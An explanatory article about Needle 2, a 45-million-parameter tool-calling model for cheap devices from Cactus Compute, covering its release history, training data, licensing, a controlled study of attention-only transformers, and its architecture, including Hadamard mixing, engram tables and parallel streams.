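# Needle 2: a 14 MB tool-calling model for small devices

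## What Needle 2 is and where it came from

Needle 2 is a small language model that turns a request in everyday words into an instruction a program can execute. The company Cactus Compute released it in August 2026 for cheap hardware such as budget phones, watches and smart-home devices. Unlike a chatbot, it answers nearly every input by filling in the arguments of a function.

Suppose that someone tells a lighting app to "dim the living room to 30". The app has a function, `set_lights`, which needs to know the room, whether the lights should be on, and how bright they should be. In an example from Cactus' *Needle 2*, the model card that accompanies the published model, the answer contains this:

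`{"name": "set_lights", "arguments": {"room": "living room", "on": true, "brightness": 30}}`

This is a tool call, structured output that names a function and gives its arguments. Needle only writes the call, and the app executes it. For each function the model can call, the developer supplies a schema, a machine-readable description of the function's name, fields, types and permitted values. The schema for `set_lights` defines the room as text, "on" as true or false, and brightness as a whole number from 0 to 100. It requires only the first two. The same mechanism can extract data from documents. If a developer declares a schema for a receipt and passes in the text of one, the call's arguments are the merchant, the total and so on.

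Like other language models, Needle reads and writes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Needle 2 has 45 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while chat models have billions. The transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer lets each token draw information from earlier tokens, so the model can look back at "living room" while it fills in the room. A feed-forward layer then transforms each token separately. Feed-forward layers hold most of a standard transformer's parameters, and researchers often think of them as where a model stores its facts.

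Quantisation means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. At the common 16 bits each, Needle 2's 45 million parameters would take up 90 MB. Needle 2 uses roughly 2 bits per parameter on average, so they take up about 11 MB. The whole file, which includes the software that runs the model, is 14 MB.

Cactus Compute makes models and software that run on a person's own device instead of in a data centre. Before Needle, it was building an inference engine, the program that carries out a model's arithmetic, for phones and wearables. Its page for the engine lists Y Combinator, the University of Oxford, Google and Salesforce among the places its team came from. The Needle 2 card has eight authors, headed by Henry Ndubuaku, who also presented the models on the forum Hacker News. Needle takes only text, so a spoken request has to be transcribed first. Cactus added a transcriber in October 2026,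 announced in *Whistle* (Mroz and Ndubuaku, 2026), and a vision model in November, described in *Mirage* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026). Both run on the same engine as Needle. The company gives Needle away and offers paid help with custom schemas, hardware tuning and further training. Cactus is the only source for most of what is known about how it built the model.

### The first Needle

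Cactus published the first Needle on May 12, 2026, according to Morelli's *Cactus Compute distilled Gemini into a 26M tool-calling model*. It had 26 million parameters by the company's count. Cactus built it partly to test an idea about what tool calling involves. Ndubuaku's *Needle* described the task as "retrieval-and-assembly", in which the model matches the request to a function name, extracts the argument values from the request and writes them in the right format. On this view, almost everything the model needs is already in the request and the schemas. Feed-forward layers, which supply facts missing from the input, would then waste space in such a small network, so Cactus left them out and named the result a Simple Attention Network.

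Cactus' *Needle*, the model card for that first version, gives the layout. A 12-layer encoder reads the input, and an 8-layer decoder writes the call one token at a time. Each decoder layer attends first to what the decoder has already written and then, through cross-attention, to the encoder's output. Cross-attention carries a value such as "San Francisco" from the request into the call, and Ndubuaku considered it the right basic operation for the job. In a July 2026 paper, Cactus ran a controlled test of whether a network can do without feed-forward layers. Needle 2 has a lightweight replacement for them.

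Training had two stages. In pretraining, the model learned general patterns from 200 billion tokens, which took 27 hours on 16 of Google's TPU v6e chips. Post-training, which teaches a model its particular job, took 45 minutes and used 2 billion tokens of function-call examples. Cactus generated the examples with Google's Gemini, specifically Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite according to Morelli. They covered 15 categories, including timers, messaging, navigation and smart-home control.

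Cactus described this as distilling Gemini, which is true in the loose sense that the first Needle learned from text Gemini had written. Strict distillation trains a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a large one assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models do not share those probabilities, as the commenter NitpickLawyer pointed out in the discussion below HenryNdubuaku's launch post, *Show HN*.

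### Needle 2 and its successor

Needle 2 followed three months later. Cactus did not date its announcement, so the best available release date is August 10, 2026, the date of the news summary *Cactus releases Needle 2, a compact LLM for various devices* (2026). Needle 3 had replaced it by September 20, when the Japanese blog post *8MB台で動く小型端末向け基盤モデル「Needle 3」が狙うもの* (technews, 2026) described the newer model as already public. The web page where Cactus announced Needle 2 now presents Needle 3.

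| Model | Release in 2026 | Parameters | File size | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Needle | May 12 | 26 million | 14 MB | 200 billion + 2 billion |
| Needle 2 | about August 10 | 45 million | 14 MB | 115 billion + 38 billion |
| Needle 3 | by September 20 | 29–121 million | 8–29 MB | 360 billion |

The first two files are the same size because the first Needle used 4 bits per parameter and Needle 2 uses about half as many. Using fewer bits usually reduces quality somewhat, and in the thread for *Show HN*, the August launch post, a reader asked why Cactus had not stayed at 4. HenryNdubuaku answered that many people had put the first Needle on microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and gadgets, and that the company did not want to abandon them for better benchmark scores. A running session of Needle 2 uses about 28 MB of memory, however long it lasts.

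Needle 2 was trained on fewer tokens than the first version, 153 billion against 202 billion, but on 19 times as many in post-training, which grew from 1% of the total to a quarter. Cactus describes the data as consumer-device actions (smart home, phone, wearables, television, car) and extracting data from text, and says the post-training examples include short reasoning traces. Cactus did not mention Gemini or any other teacher model when it announced Needle 2. When a commenter asked whether small models are made by deleting most of a large one, HenryNdubuaku replied that Cactus had trained this one from scratch.

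Cactus compares its total with the 19 trillion tokens used to train LFM2.5-230M, a general model from Liquid AI with 230 million parameters. That is over 120 times as much text, and about 24 times as much per parameter. Cactus reports that each model beats the other on some tool-calling benchmarks. If so, text chosen for the task can make up for a great deal of general text, at least on that task. But the models also differ in design, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the design.

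Needle 3 went back towards more data and more parameters. Cactus' *Needle 3* describes a network that developers can cut to any depth from 2 to 20 layers, which is why its parameter count and file size are ranges. Needle 2 was still listed on Hugging Face after Needle 3 was added, with about 41,100 downloads compared with 4,350 for Needle 3, though Needle 3 had had less time to find users.

### The case for a narrow task

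Cactus calls the reasoning behind Needle its "bet", and part of it concerns hardware. The company argues that recent talk of AI on personal devices has meant Macs and PCs, yet there are only about 1.5 billion PCs, compared with more than 21 billion connected devices. In emerging markets, most phones sell for under $200. Adding up budget phones, Raspberry Pis (cheap single-board computers), wearables, small robots and home devices, Cactus estimates that about four in five devices outside the data centre cost less than $200. It cites no survey for this figure, so it is a rough estimate. The typical device Cactus has in mind has a few hundred megabytes of memory and no graphics processor or AI accelerator.

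Commenters in the launch thread questioned Needle 2's size, since a few hundred megabytes would hold a far larger model. One, nater5000, called the size "pretty arbitrary" and asked what improvement 28 or 140 MB would bring, given that a Raspberry Pi 5 has ample room. Another suggested that a 14 MB model was meant for $20 devices rather than $200 ones. HenryNdubuaku's remark about microcontrollers probably explains the size better than the $200 threshold does. Needle 3 partly addresses the criticism, with a full version about twice as large.

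Cactus is also betting that 45 million parameters are enough for the task. A lamp, a watch or a robot already exposes its abilities as functions with typed parameters, so according to Cactus, the model only has to work out which function a messy sentence refers to and with which values. That requires no world knowledge or open-ended prose.

This is most convincing when the request contains the answer, as "set a timer for ten minutes" does. It is less convincing for the lamp, because "dim the living room to 30" doesn't specify that the lights should be on. The model needs a little world knowledge, that a dimmed lamp is still lit, to derive "on: true" from "dim", as it does in the model card's sample output. Some functions also require the model to write prose. The commenter fennecfoxy asked the first Needle to tell a boss about a late arrival, and remarked afterwards that such a request requires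 the model to write the body of an email as well as extract an address.

Needle 2's own design partly supports this point, because it includes engram tables, which are lookup tables of learned vectors indexed by short sequences of recent tokens. HenryNdubuaku told a commenter that in the company's tests these tables restored world knowledge as feed-forward layers would, without the computation those layers require. The bet is therefore defensible only in a weaker form, that commanding a device takes little world knowledge and a very small model has room for it.

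Another objection is that such a narrow task may not need a language model at all. The commenter yorwba wondered how 14 MB of regular expressions, which are text patterns for recognising fixed phrasings, would do in Needle's place if a large language model did the tedious work of writing them. The main argument for a model is that patterns miss any wording nobody foresaw. But a pattern system can report that it found no match, whereas a model may pick the wrong function. Cactus has since moved towards combining the two. In Needle 3, a developer can attach patterns to a function so that matching requests always reach it.

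Cactus relies on escalation for requests the model can't handle. Each answer comes with a confidence score, and an app can ask the user again or pass a low-scoring request to a larger model in the cloud. This is only worthwhile if most requests are routine and the score is good at identifying the exceptions. Cactus says that escalation "stays rare" because most requests to devices are routine control, but it gives no rate. Writing about Needle 3, technews found the choice of a narrow use more interesting than the small size. That seems right for Needle 2 as well, because the small size is only practical if the range of requests stays narrow.

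### What "open" covers

Cactus calls Needle 2 an open model. The weights are on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The company also publishes code for training the model further on a developer's own functions (fine-tuning) and a pipeline that generates extra training examples from a few samples.

The training corpus is proprietary, so nobody outside the company can retrain Needle 2 from scratch or check whether its training data included questions from the public benchmarks, or close copies of them. For a model this small, the corpus may also be the most valuable part. Commenters in the launch thread thought the computing cost of training such a model was trivial, and salamo, who had built a similarly small one, said the expensive work was curating the data and evaluating the result. Cactus was more open with the first Needle, which it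 released under the equally permissive MIT licence along with the code that had generated its dataset.

The engine's openness is less clear. The Needle 2 card points to the company's GitHub repository for "source, engine, and training code", which suggests that the engine's source is there. But developers download a compiled library for each platform, and docs.rs' *needle_lib*, the documentation for an outside developer's Rust library, also refers to "precompiled native engines". Cactus's separate general-purpose engine is "source-available", so people can inspect its code under the company's own licence. None of this establishes that an outsider can rebuild Needle 2's engine from source, and anyone who has to audit it or move it to an unsupported chip would need to find out first.

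With Needle 3, Cactus also reserves 2-bit quantisation for its hosted platform. It uses this quantisation for the version it ships, but developers who fine-tune the model with the free Python package get a 4-bit file.

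## A controlled experiment: removing feed-forward layers

When Cactus released the first Needle, it compared the model only with other companies' models, which differed in size, training text and much else. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether leaving out the feed-forward layers had helped or hurt. In July 2026, eight people at the company published *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026). They trained small language models with and without feed-forward layers on the same text and compared how well the models predicted the next token. Removing the layers made predictions much worse, but using the freed parameters for extra attention layers made up nearly all of the difference.

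Unlike the first Needle, the models in the study are plain decoders, which process input and generate output in a single stack of layers. The study calls its attention-only models Simple Attention Networks. Cactus also uses that name for Needle 2, which has a different design.

### Storage and routing

The experiment is relevant to the common view that a transformer's feed-forward layers store information, while its attention layers only route information from one token to another.

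In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) tested this on transformers with one attention layer and one feed-forward block. They trained a model to memorise random 100-bit strings and then trained it on a new set, after which it had forgotten the old ones. When they restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the old strings rose above chance with no further training, so at least part of the memory was in the feed-forward block. Attention mattered too, because models with attention weights held at zero never learned the strings.

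This shows where a transformer stores facts when it has both kinds of layer, not that attention layers can't store them. Attention layers seem to learn facts more slowly, but they can eventually hold about as many. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of fact each model had stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without feed-forward layers. After only 100 exposures, the models without feed-forward layers stored less, by a factor of more than 1.5. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nichani and colleagues that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact in a synthetic task if either its attention parameters or its feed-forward parameters grow roughly in proportion to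 the number of facts.

### Three matched comparisons

Deleting feed-forward layers is hard to evaluate fairly because it reduces three things at once: the number of parameters, the computation for each token, and the number of successive transformations each token passes through.

In the Cactus study, an attention layer has about 0.79 million parameters and a feed-forward layer about 3.15 million. A standard block contains one of each, so it has about as many parameters as five attention layers. Removing the feed-forward layers from a 20-layer standard transformer shrinks it from 87 million parameters to 24 million. If the smaller model then predicts text less well, the cause could be the absence of feed-forward layers or simply the loss of 63 million parameters.

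Ndubuaku and colleagues dealt with this by comparing one attention-only model with three standard transformers, matched to it in depth, training compute and parameter count respectively. The transformer with the same number of parameters has only 4 blocks. The one with the same compute has 9 blocks and nearly twice the parameters of the attention-only model. It can have more parameters because attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes compute but no parameters, and the attention-only model does this in all 20 layers.

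| Model | Layers or blocks | Parameters | Billions of operations per training token | Loss in nats | Lead over attention-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 20 | 24.13 million | 0.40 | 2.0685 | – |
| Standard, same depth | 20 | 87.06 million | 0.72 | 1.5982 | 0.470 |
| Standard, same compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.39 | 1.8059 | 0.263 |
| Standard, same parameters (two clean runs) | 4 | 24.12 million | 0.20 | 2.0650 | about 0.0055 |

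Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that correct token, measured in nats. The model's loss is the average over text it never saw in training. If one model's loss is 1 nat lower than another's, it typically gives the correct token about 2.7 times as much probability. A difference of 0.470 nats corresponds to 1.6 times as much, 0.263 to 1.3 times, and 0.0055 to about half a percent more.

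The training text was SYNTH, a synthetic corpus of 68 billion tokens from the company PleIAs. Each document has a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The main models trained on 105 billion tokens, about one and a half passes through the corpus, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Across the study, the models ranged from 6 million to 87 million parameters.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can easily skew such a comparison because a rate that suits one design may hold back another. The researchers therefore tried several rates for each design in runs of 5 billion tokens, and if the best rate was at the edge of the range, they extended the range until results got worse. With Muon, the training algorithm used in the main runs, the standard transformer did best at twice the attention-only model's best rate. Using the attention-only model's rate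 would have raised the transformer's loss in these short runs by 0.008 nats, which is more than the final gap between the two designs at matched parameters.

Training also starts from random numbers, so runs from different starting points, or seeds, end with slightly different losses. Ndubuaku and colleagues trained the parameter-matched pair from three seeds. To gauge how small a difference in loss could still be meaningful, they also trained two versions of one model that should have behaved identically. Their final losses differed by 0.0015 nats.

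### How much the deletion costs

The transformers with the same depth and the same compute clearly beat the model without feed-forward layers, as expected given that they have 3.6 and 1.8 times as many parameters. Their lead contradicts Cactus's claim in May, if read literally, that feed-forward parameters are "wasted at this scale". In the parameter-matched comparison, parameters are about as useful in attention layers as in feed-forward layers.

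In that comparison, the standard transformer finished ahead by 0.0055 and 0.0054 nats on two seeds and behind by 0.0491 on the third. The standard run on the third seed stayed within 0.002 nats of a related run for the first 99,000 of about 100,000 steps. It then became unstable, and its gradient, which the training algorithm uses to correct the parameters, tripled over the last 800 steps. Leaving this run out of the headline figure is reasonable, because late instability is a poor measure of what a design can learn. No attention-only run in the main comparison failed this way, which counts slightly in that design's favour.

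Ndubuaku and colleagues call the gap a tiny but real effect because it is the same in the two clean pairs to within 0.0001 nats. Their averages make this less certain. They imply that the attention-only run on the third seed ended at about 2.065 nats, roughly 0.006 below the other two attention-only runs and level with the clean standard runs. This is why the two losses in the table differ by only 0.0035. If the standard run on that seed had ended at the same loss as the other two standard runs, the pair would have been close to a tie. The choice of seed therefore matters about as much as the choice of design, and the standard transformer's true lead is probably between 0 and 0.006 nats.

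The gap shrank with more training, from 0.046 nats at 5 billion tokens to 0.019 at 30 billion, in separate runs. At 5 billion tokens, each design used its own best training algorithm, and with Muon for both the gap would be 0.029. The gap still narrows in that case, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about facts that a model has seen 100 or 1,000 times. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had also found that feed-forward layers speed up training. It compared an attention-only model of 122 million parameters with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, an older standard transformer, both trained on web text. The attention-only model was 0.06 nats worse on Wikipedia articles and 0.23 better on Penn Treebank, another standard test text. The paper did not match compute and depth separately, but the two designs were still close in models about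 five times as large as Cactus's main pair.

In the Cactus study, the gap did not widen as the models grew. At 31.5 billion tokens, the attention-only design was ahead by 0.045 nats in the smallest pair, where the standard transformer had only 2 blocks. It was behind by about 0.02 nats at every size from 16 million to 57 million parameters (not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors).

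The parameter-matched comparison may put the standard transformer at a disadvantage, because the researchers report searching for the best depth only for the attention-only design. They also tried that design with 8, 32 and 48 layers at the same parameter count and found that 20 worked best. A narrower standard transformer with more than 4 blocks, or one with smaller feed-forward layers, might have done better than the one they used. Allen-Zhu and Li's tests give some reason to suspect this, because making the feed-forward layers much smaller did no noticeable harm, even at 100 exposures, where removing them entirely did harm.

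Deep attention-only stacks also need query-key normalisation, which rescales the vectors for each token before an attention layer compares them. With this step, the study's models trained without trouble even at 48 layers, but training broke down at the chosen learning rate when it was left out.

### Where the remaining gap lies

Every SYNTH document contains a question, reasoning and an answer, so Ndubuaku and colleagues could compare the models on each part. After 31 billion training tokens, the attention-only model's loss was higher than that of the model with feed-forward layers by 0.052 nats on questions, 0.008 on reasoning and 0.011 on answers. After 105 billion, its loss was still 0.038 nats higher on questions, but 0.004 lower on reasoning and 0.007 lower on answers. Questions make up only 5.8% of the tokens. They come at the start of a document, so there is little earlier text to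 help predict the next word.

The researchers had predicted that the gap would be largest on the answers to memorisation exercises, as the storage account suggests, but the attention-only model did better on those. They then revised the account, proposing that feed-forward layers help when the context contains little useful information.

The attention-only model was ahead overall by 0.0025 nats on the documents in this analysis, nearly all of which came from the training data, but behind by 0.0055 nats on unseen text. If feed-forward layers mainly helped a model remember its training text, the standard transformer should have compared better with the attention-only model on familiar documents than on unseen text, but it compared worse. This is only a hint, because the two samples also differ in their mix of documents.

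To test the revised account, Ndubuaku and colleagues predicted the gap for another pair before training it. They reasoned that the gap should be wider on ordinary web text, between 0.02 and 0.05 nats, because most words in such text are only weakly determined by the words before them. They then trained the pair on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and measured a gap of 0.040. This is about twice the gap on SYNTH after a similar amount of training, and is the best evidence for the account. However, it comes from a single pair, and the predicted range was generous, starting barely above the 0.019 measured on SYNTH.

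The benchmark results are more mixed. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions with a passage that contains the answer, the attention-only model scored 0.742 and the parameter-matched transformer 0.661, where guessing would give 0.25. The worst of the three attention-only runs beat the best standard run. On Lambada, where a model has to supply the last word of a story passage, the attention-only model scored lower, at 0.111 against 0.134. Ndubuaku and colleagues attribute this to the same division between routing and storage, with SciQ depending on routing and Lambada on storage.

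That description of Lambada fits poorly with the test's purpose. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) chose passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone, so they meant it as a test of using context. The Cactus researchers reply that stories are unfamiliar to a model trained on SYNTH, so it has to rely on its weights. They note in support that the attention-only model of the web-trained pair was ahead on Lambada, with 0.203 against 0.181. But the same pair tied on SciQ, at 0.705 and 0.707, so the attention-only model's advantage on SciQ also depends on the training text. In Wang and colleagues' web-trained comparison, GPT-2 kept a small lead on Lambada, 0.40 against 0.38. And the 87-million-parameter transformer, which has by far the most feed-forward capacity in the study, scored no better on Lambada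 than the attention-only model. If a task can count as routing or storage depending on the training text, the explanation can fit almost any of these scores, so the scores add little to the web-text test.

Ndubuaku and colleagues fixed eight predictions in advance, and two failed outright. One was about memorisation. The other was that the two designs would respond differently to repeated training text, but even about 18 passes through the same 2 million documents made little difference to either. Part of another prediction also failed, because the learned gates that scale each layer's contribution made no difference to performance.

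### What an attention layer can't do

Ndubuaku and colleagues also prove what a network loses along with its feed-forward layers. The argument follows from how an attention layer works. The layer holds a vector for each token. It multiplies that vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens, and turns the scores into weights a₁, a₂, … that are positive and add up to 1. Then it forms the weighted average of the values,

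a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

multiplies the result by another fixed matrix and adds it to the token's vector.

A weighted average always lies within the range of the values it averages. A weighted average of 10 and 20, for example, can't be 25. The last matrix can stretch or rotate the average, but does so in the same way for every token. In this sense, an attention layer selects and carries content that is already in the context.

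Once the attention weights are set, every remaining step in the layer is linear, so the layer's response to two features together is the sum of its responses to each alone. Suppose a token's vector can contain a feature for "dim" and a feature for "kitchen". Linear steps can't produce a signal only when both are present. A feed-forward layer can produce such a signal because it applies a non-linear function to each token's vector between two matrix multiplications.

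A stack of attention layers isn't linear when there are several tokens, because the attention weights depend on the tokens. When there is only one token, its weight is always 1, and Ndubuaku and colleagues prove that the entire stack then reduces to a linear operation, apart from one rescaling factor per layer.

This suggests another explanation for the weakness on questions. Near the start of a document, an attention-only network has few tokens to attend to, so it can compute little, however much it has stored. The experiment doesn't show whether the network stores less or computes less. Since Allen-Zhu and Li found equal storage after enough training, computing less is at least as plausible an explanation as storing less.

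The limit isn't absolute, either. Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that attention can imitate a feed-forward layer if each token attends only to itself and to one extra token that never changes. The weight a token gives itself can then rise along an S-shaped curve as a feature x grows, and multiplying x by that weight gives a non-linear function that feed-forward layers commonly use. This takes one attention head (a separate set of weights a₁, a₂, …) for every neuron. The feed-forward layers in the Cactus study are 2,048 neurons wide, while its attention layers have only 8 heads.

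### What this supports for Needle 2

The pattern of losses suits a tool-calling model. The attention-only design was worst at predicting the words of a question, which a tool-calling model only has to read. Such a model mostly writes values taken from the request, which is closer to the reasoning and answers in SYNTH, where the attention-only model did slightly better. Ndubuaku and colleagues did not measure tool calling, however, so this is an inference from results on ordinary text.

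An outside experiment comes somewhat closer to the task. In *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?*, Tomar (2026) trained small decoders to find the part of an image that a phrase describes. A large pretrained model had already processed the image and the phrase, so the decoder mostly had to look things up. On the one test set where removing feed-forward layers clearly hurt, accuracy fell from 27.54% to 27.01%. Doubling the number of attention blocks restored the original parameter count and brought accuracy to 27.79%, which is within the margin of error of the standard decoder's result. The deeper decoder needed about 1.7 times the computation. The pretrained model kept its own feed-forward layers, so the result applies only to the last stage of a larger system.

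The attention-only model in the Cactus study also needs more computation than the standard transformer, about twice as much per token at matched parameters and 2,048 tokens of context. Most of the extra computation goes into comparing tokens with one another, so it falls as the context gets shorter. Calculating from the study's figures gives a ratio of about 1.2 at 256 tokens, the sliding-window length that Cactus reports for Needle 2.

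Deeper models also need more memory. While a model runs, every attention layer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache, so 20 layers store five times as many as 4. At 16 bits per number, the study's attention-only model would need about 42 MB of cache for 2,048 tokens, and the standard one about 8 MB. Ndubuaku and colleagues recommend attention-only models for devices where the number of parameters is the tightest limit. But their standard transformer, with the same number of parameters, predicted text at least as well using half the computation and a fifth of the cache. The study shows that a small model can work without feed-forward layers, but the evidence that it works better without them comes mainly from SciQ, where the advantage disappeared when the models were trained on other text.

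Needle 2 doesn't go that far. Its model card refers readers to the July paper "for the design and ablations", an ablation being a test in which researchers remove one part of a model and measure what changes. The paper has ablations of normalisation, gates and depth. It doesn't test compression to 2 bits or the parts that set Needle 2 apart from a plain attention-only model: the Hadamard mixing that stands in for feed-forward layers, the engram tables, and the four parallel streams that carry each token's vector through the network. The paper most clearly supports Needle 2's use of sandwich normalisation, which rescales a layer's output as well as its input. Of the variants that Ndubuaku and colleagues tried on the 20-layer attention-only model, this brought the only improvement they count as real, 0.009 nats.

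## The network that was shipped

Needle 2 puts back much of what a plain attention-only network lacks, in forms that use fewer resources. It is a single stack of 27 layers that represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers.

To process the token "room" in "dim the living room to 30", the network fetches the token's vector from an embedding table and starts four parallel streams with it. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then Hadamard mixing, which replaces the feed-forward layer, combines the token's own 512 numbers with one another. Both steps read from the streams and add their results back to them. At two of the 27 layers, the network also adds a vector from the engram tables. After the last layer, it merges the streams and compares the result with the embedding table to score every possible next token.

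### Attention with shared keys and values

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, so one head can attend to the name of a room while another attends to a number. In the original design, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Needle 2 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one stored set of keys and values but keep separate queries, so they can still attend to different things.

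In their July study, Ndubuaku and colleagues used 8 query heads and 4 key-value heads in models that were also 512 wide. If Needle 2 uses the same head counts, each token's keys and values take up 512 numbers per layer, instead of 1,024 with 8 key-value heads, and the matrices that produce them are half the size.

### Hadamard mixing

A feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector by large learned matrices. Even a 512-by-512 matrix has 262,144 parameters, and the processor has to read them all for every token it generates. Cactus replaced these matrices with a Walsh–Hadamard transform and learned diagonals. The transform mixes the numbers in the vector by adding and subtracting them in a fixed pattern, so it has no parameters. A diagonal is a list of multipliers, one for each number in the vector.

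With four numbers, the transform looks like this:

| Output | Combination | Result for the inputs 4, 2, 0, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) | 4 |
| y₂ | ½(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄) | 0 |
| y₃ | ½(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) | 2 |
| y₄ | ½(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄) | 2 |

Every output depends on every input. The factor of ½ keeps the vector's length the same, so the squares of the numbers add up to 24 before and after.

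A program can compute the four sums together by first taking the sum and difference within each pair, which turns 4, 2, 0, 2 into 6, 2, 2, −2. It then does the same across the pairs to get 8, 0, 4, 4, and halves each number. If the diagonal is 1, 3, 0.5, −1, the final result is 4, 0, 1, −2. Because the halving can be folded into the learned multipliers, the transform and one diagonal together need 4 parameters, 4 multiplications and 8 additions or subtractions, compared with 16 parameters, 16 multiplications and 12 additions for a dense matrix.

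The difference grows quickly with width. For 512 numbers, the transform takes nine rounds of 512 additions or subtractions, 4,608 in all, and each diagonal adds 512 parameters and 512 multiplications. The dense matrix needs 262,144 parameters and 262,144 multiplications.

In exchange, the network can learn far fewer ways of mixing numbers. Suppose it transforms four numbers, scales them with a diagonal matrix and transforms them back. The weight from x₂ to the first output then equals the weight from x₄ to the third, whatever the diagonal contains. Extra diagonals before and after the transforms loosen this constraint, but each adds only 4 adjustable numbers, while a dense matrix has 16 independent ones.

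Transforms and diagonals are also linear, so by themselves they can't supply what attention layers lack, a signal that appears only when two features of a token are both present. Cactus's model card describes a gate that multiplies the output of this step by a number between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the token itself. Multiplying one function of the token by another is non-linear, so the step can do some of what a feed-forward layer does. Cactus has published no comparison with a dense layer, or with no layer at all, so it is unknown how much the step does.

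### Engram tables

The idea for the engram tables came from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a January 2026 paper by Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Their starting point was that much of language consists of fixed phrases. A transformer may need several layers to work out that the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" refer to one person. The answer is the same every time, so the model could look it up instead.

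Every token has a number, and the lookup uses a hash function to turn the numbers of the last two or three tokens into the number of a row in a table. The hash in the original design multiplies each token's number by a constant and combines the products bit by bit with XOR. Suppose that "living" is token 12, "room" is token 7, the constants are 31 and 17, and the table has 101 rows. The products are 372 and 119, XOR turns them into 259, and dividing 259 by 101 leaves a remainder of 57. The network therefore reads row 57 whenever the last two tokens are "living" and "room".

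Other pairs of tokens will also land on row 57, because there are far more pairs than rows. Cheng and colleagues reduce the damage in two ways. They use several hash functions, each with its own table, so that two phrases that collide in one table rarely collide in all of them. They also pass whatever the network retrieves through a gate:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the token's current vector, which already contains information from the rest of the sentence. The key k is made from the retrieved row, and d is the length of the two vectors. The network rescales h and k before multiplying them, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The network then multiplies a second vector made from the row, the value, by α and adds it to the token's vector. If the retrieved row doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0 and the row has little effect.

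The original multiplies the retrieved row by two learned matrices, one to produce the key and the other to produce the value. Cactus describes Needle 2's keys and values as rows of the tables themselves, so the model would not need those multiplications.

A lookup takes so little arithmetic because the network goes directly to the few rows it needs, so a table with a million rows takes no more than one with a thousand. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) calls this workload "storage-intensive yet compute-sparse". The row numbers depend only on the text, so a device can fetch the rows before the layer that uses them has started. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor, and this slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

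Their main test compared two models that each had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion of them per token. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative feed-forward layers (experts) and send each token through a few of them. In one model, engram tables with 5.7 billion parameters replaced some of the experts. After 262 billion tokens of training, the model with engram tables had a loss of 1.622, compared with 1.634 for the other. It also scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions (60.4 against 57.4), and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (55.9 against 50.9).

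In a smaller model of 3 billion parameters, adding tables lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.768, though part of that gain could come from the 1.6 billion extra parameters. A single set of tables worked best at the second layer. Splitting the same number of parameters between the second and sixth layers worked slightly better, which somewhat supports Needle 2's use of two sites.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the tables off in the trained 27-billion-parameter model. It kept 29–44% of its scores on factual questions and 81–93% on reading comprehension. The test exaggerates the damage somewhat, since the model had never run without its tables, but the gap between the two is still large. Tool calling is closer to reading comprehension, so the tables should matter most for background knowledge that a request leaves out.

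Cactus relies on the tables more heavily than DeepSeek's results support. Every model in DeepSeek's paper kept its feed-forward layers. When the researchers moved parameters from experts to tables, the loss was lowest with 20–25% of the spare parameters (those a given token doesn't use) in tables and rose beyond that. They concluded that memory can't replace computation. Needle 2 has no standard feed-forward layers and is almost 600 times smaller than the main model in the paper.

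The only evidence that the tables work in Needle 2 is a remark in *Needle2* by the developer, HenryNdubuaku, that they restored world knowledge. HenryNdubuaku was answering the commenter minimaltom, who had asked whether Cactus tried different sizes and positions for the engram layers. HenryNdubuaku added that the company had run these ablations "rigorously", but gave no figures, and the launch page has none either.

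### Four parallel streams

In a standard transformer, each layer F adds its output to the token's vector x and passes the sum, x + F(x), to the next layer. An early layer's output can therefore reach a late layer unchanged, which helps keep deep networks stable during training. This design also means that all the layers share one vector for everything they pass on.

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single vector with several parallel streams. Needle 2 has four, X₁ to X₄, each with 512 numbers. A layer first reads a weighted sum of them:

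u = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + a₃X₃ + a₄X₄

It then computes its output y from u. Each stream becomes a mixture of all four old streams plus its own share of the output:

new X₁ = P₁₁X₁ + P₁₂X₂ + P₁₃X₃ + P₁₄X₄ + b₁y

and likewise for the other three. The network calculates the reading weights a, the writing weights b and the mixing weights P afresh for each token. The attention and mixing steps still process only 512 numbers at a time, so a wider memory doesn't require wider layers.

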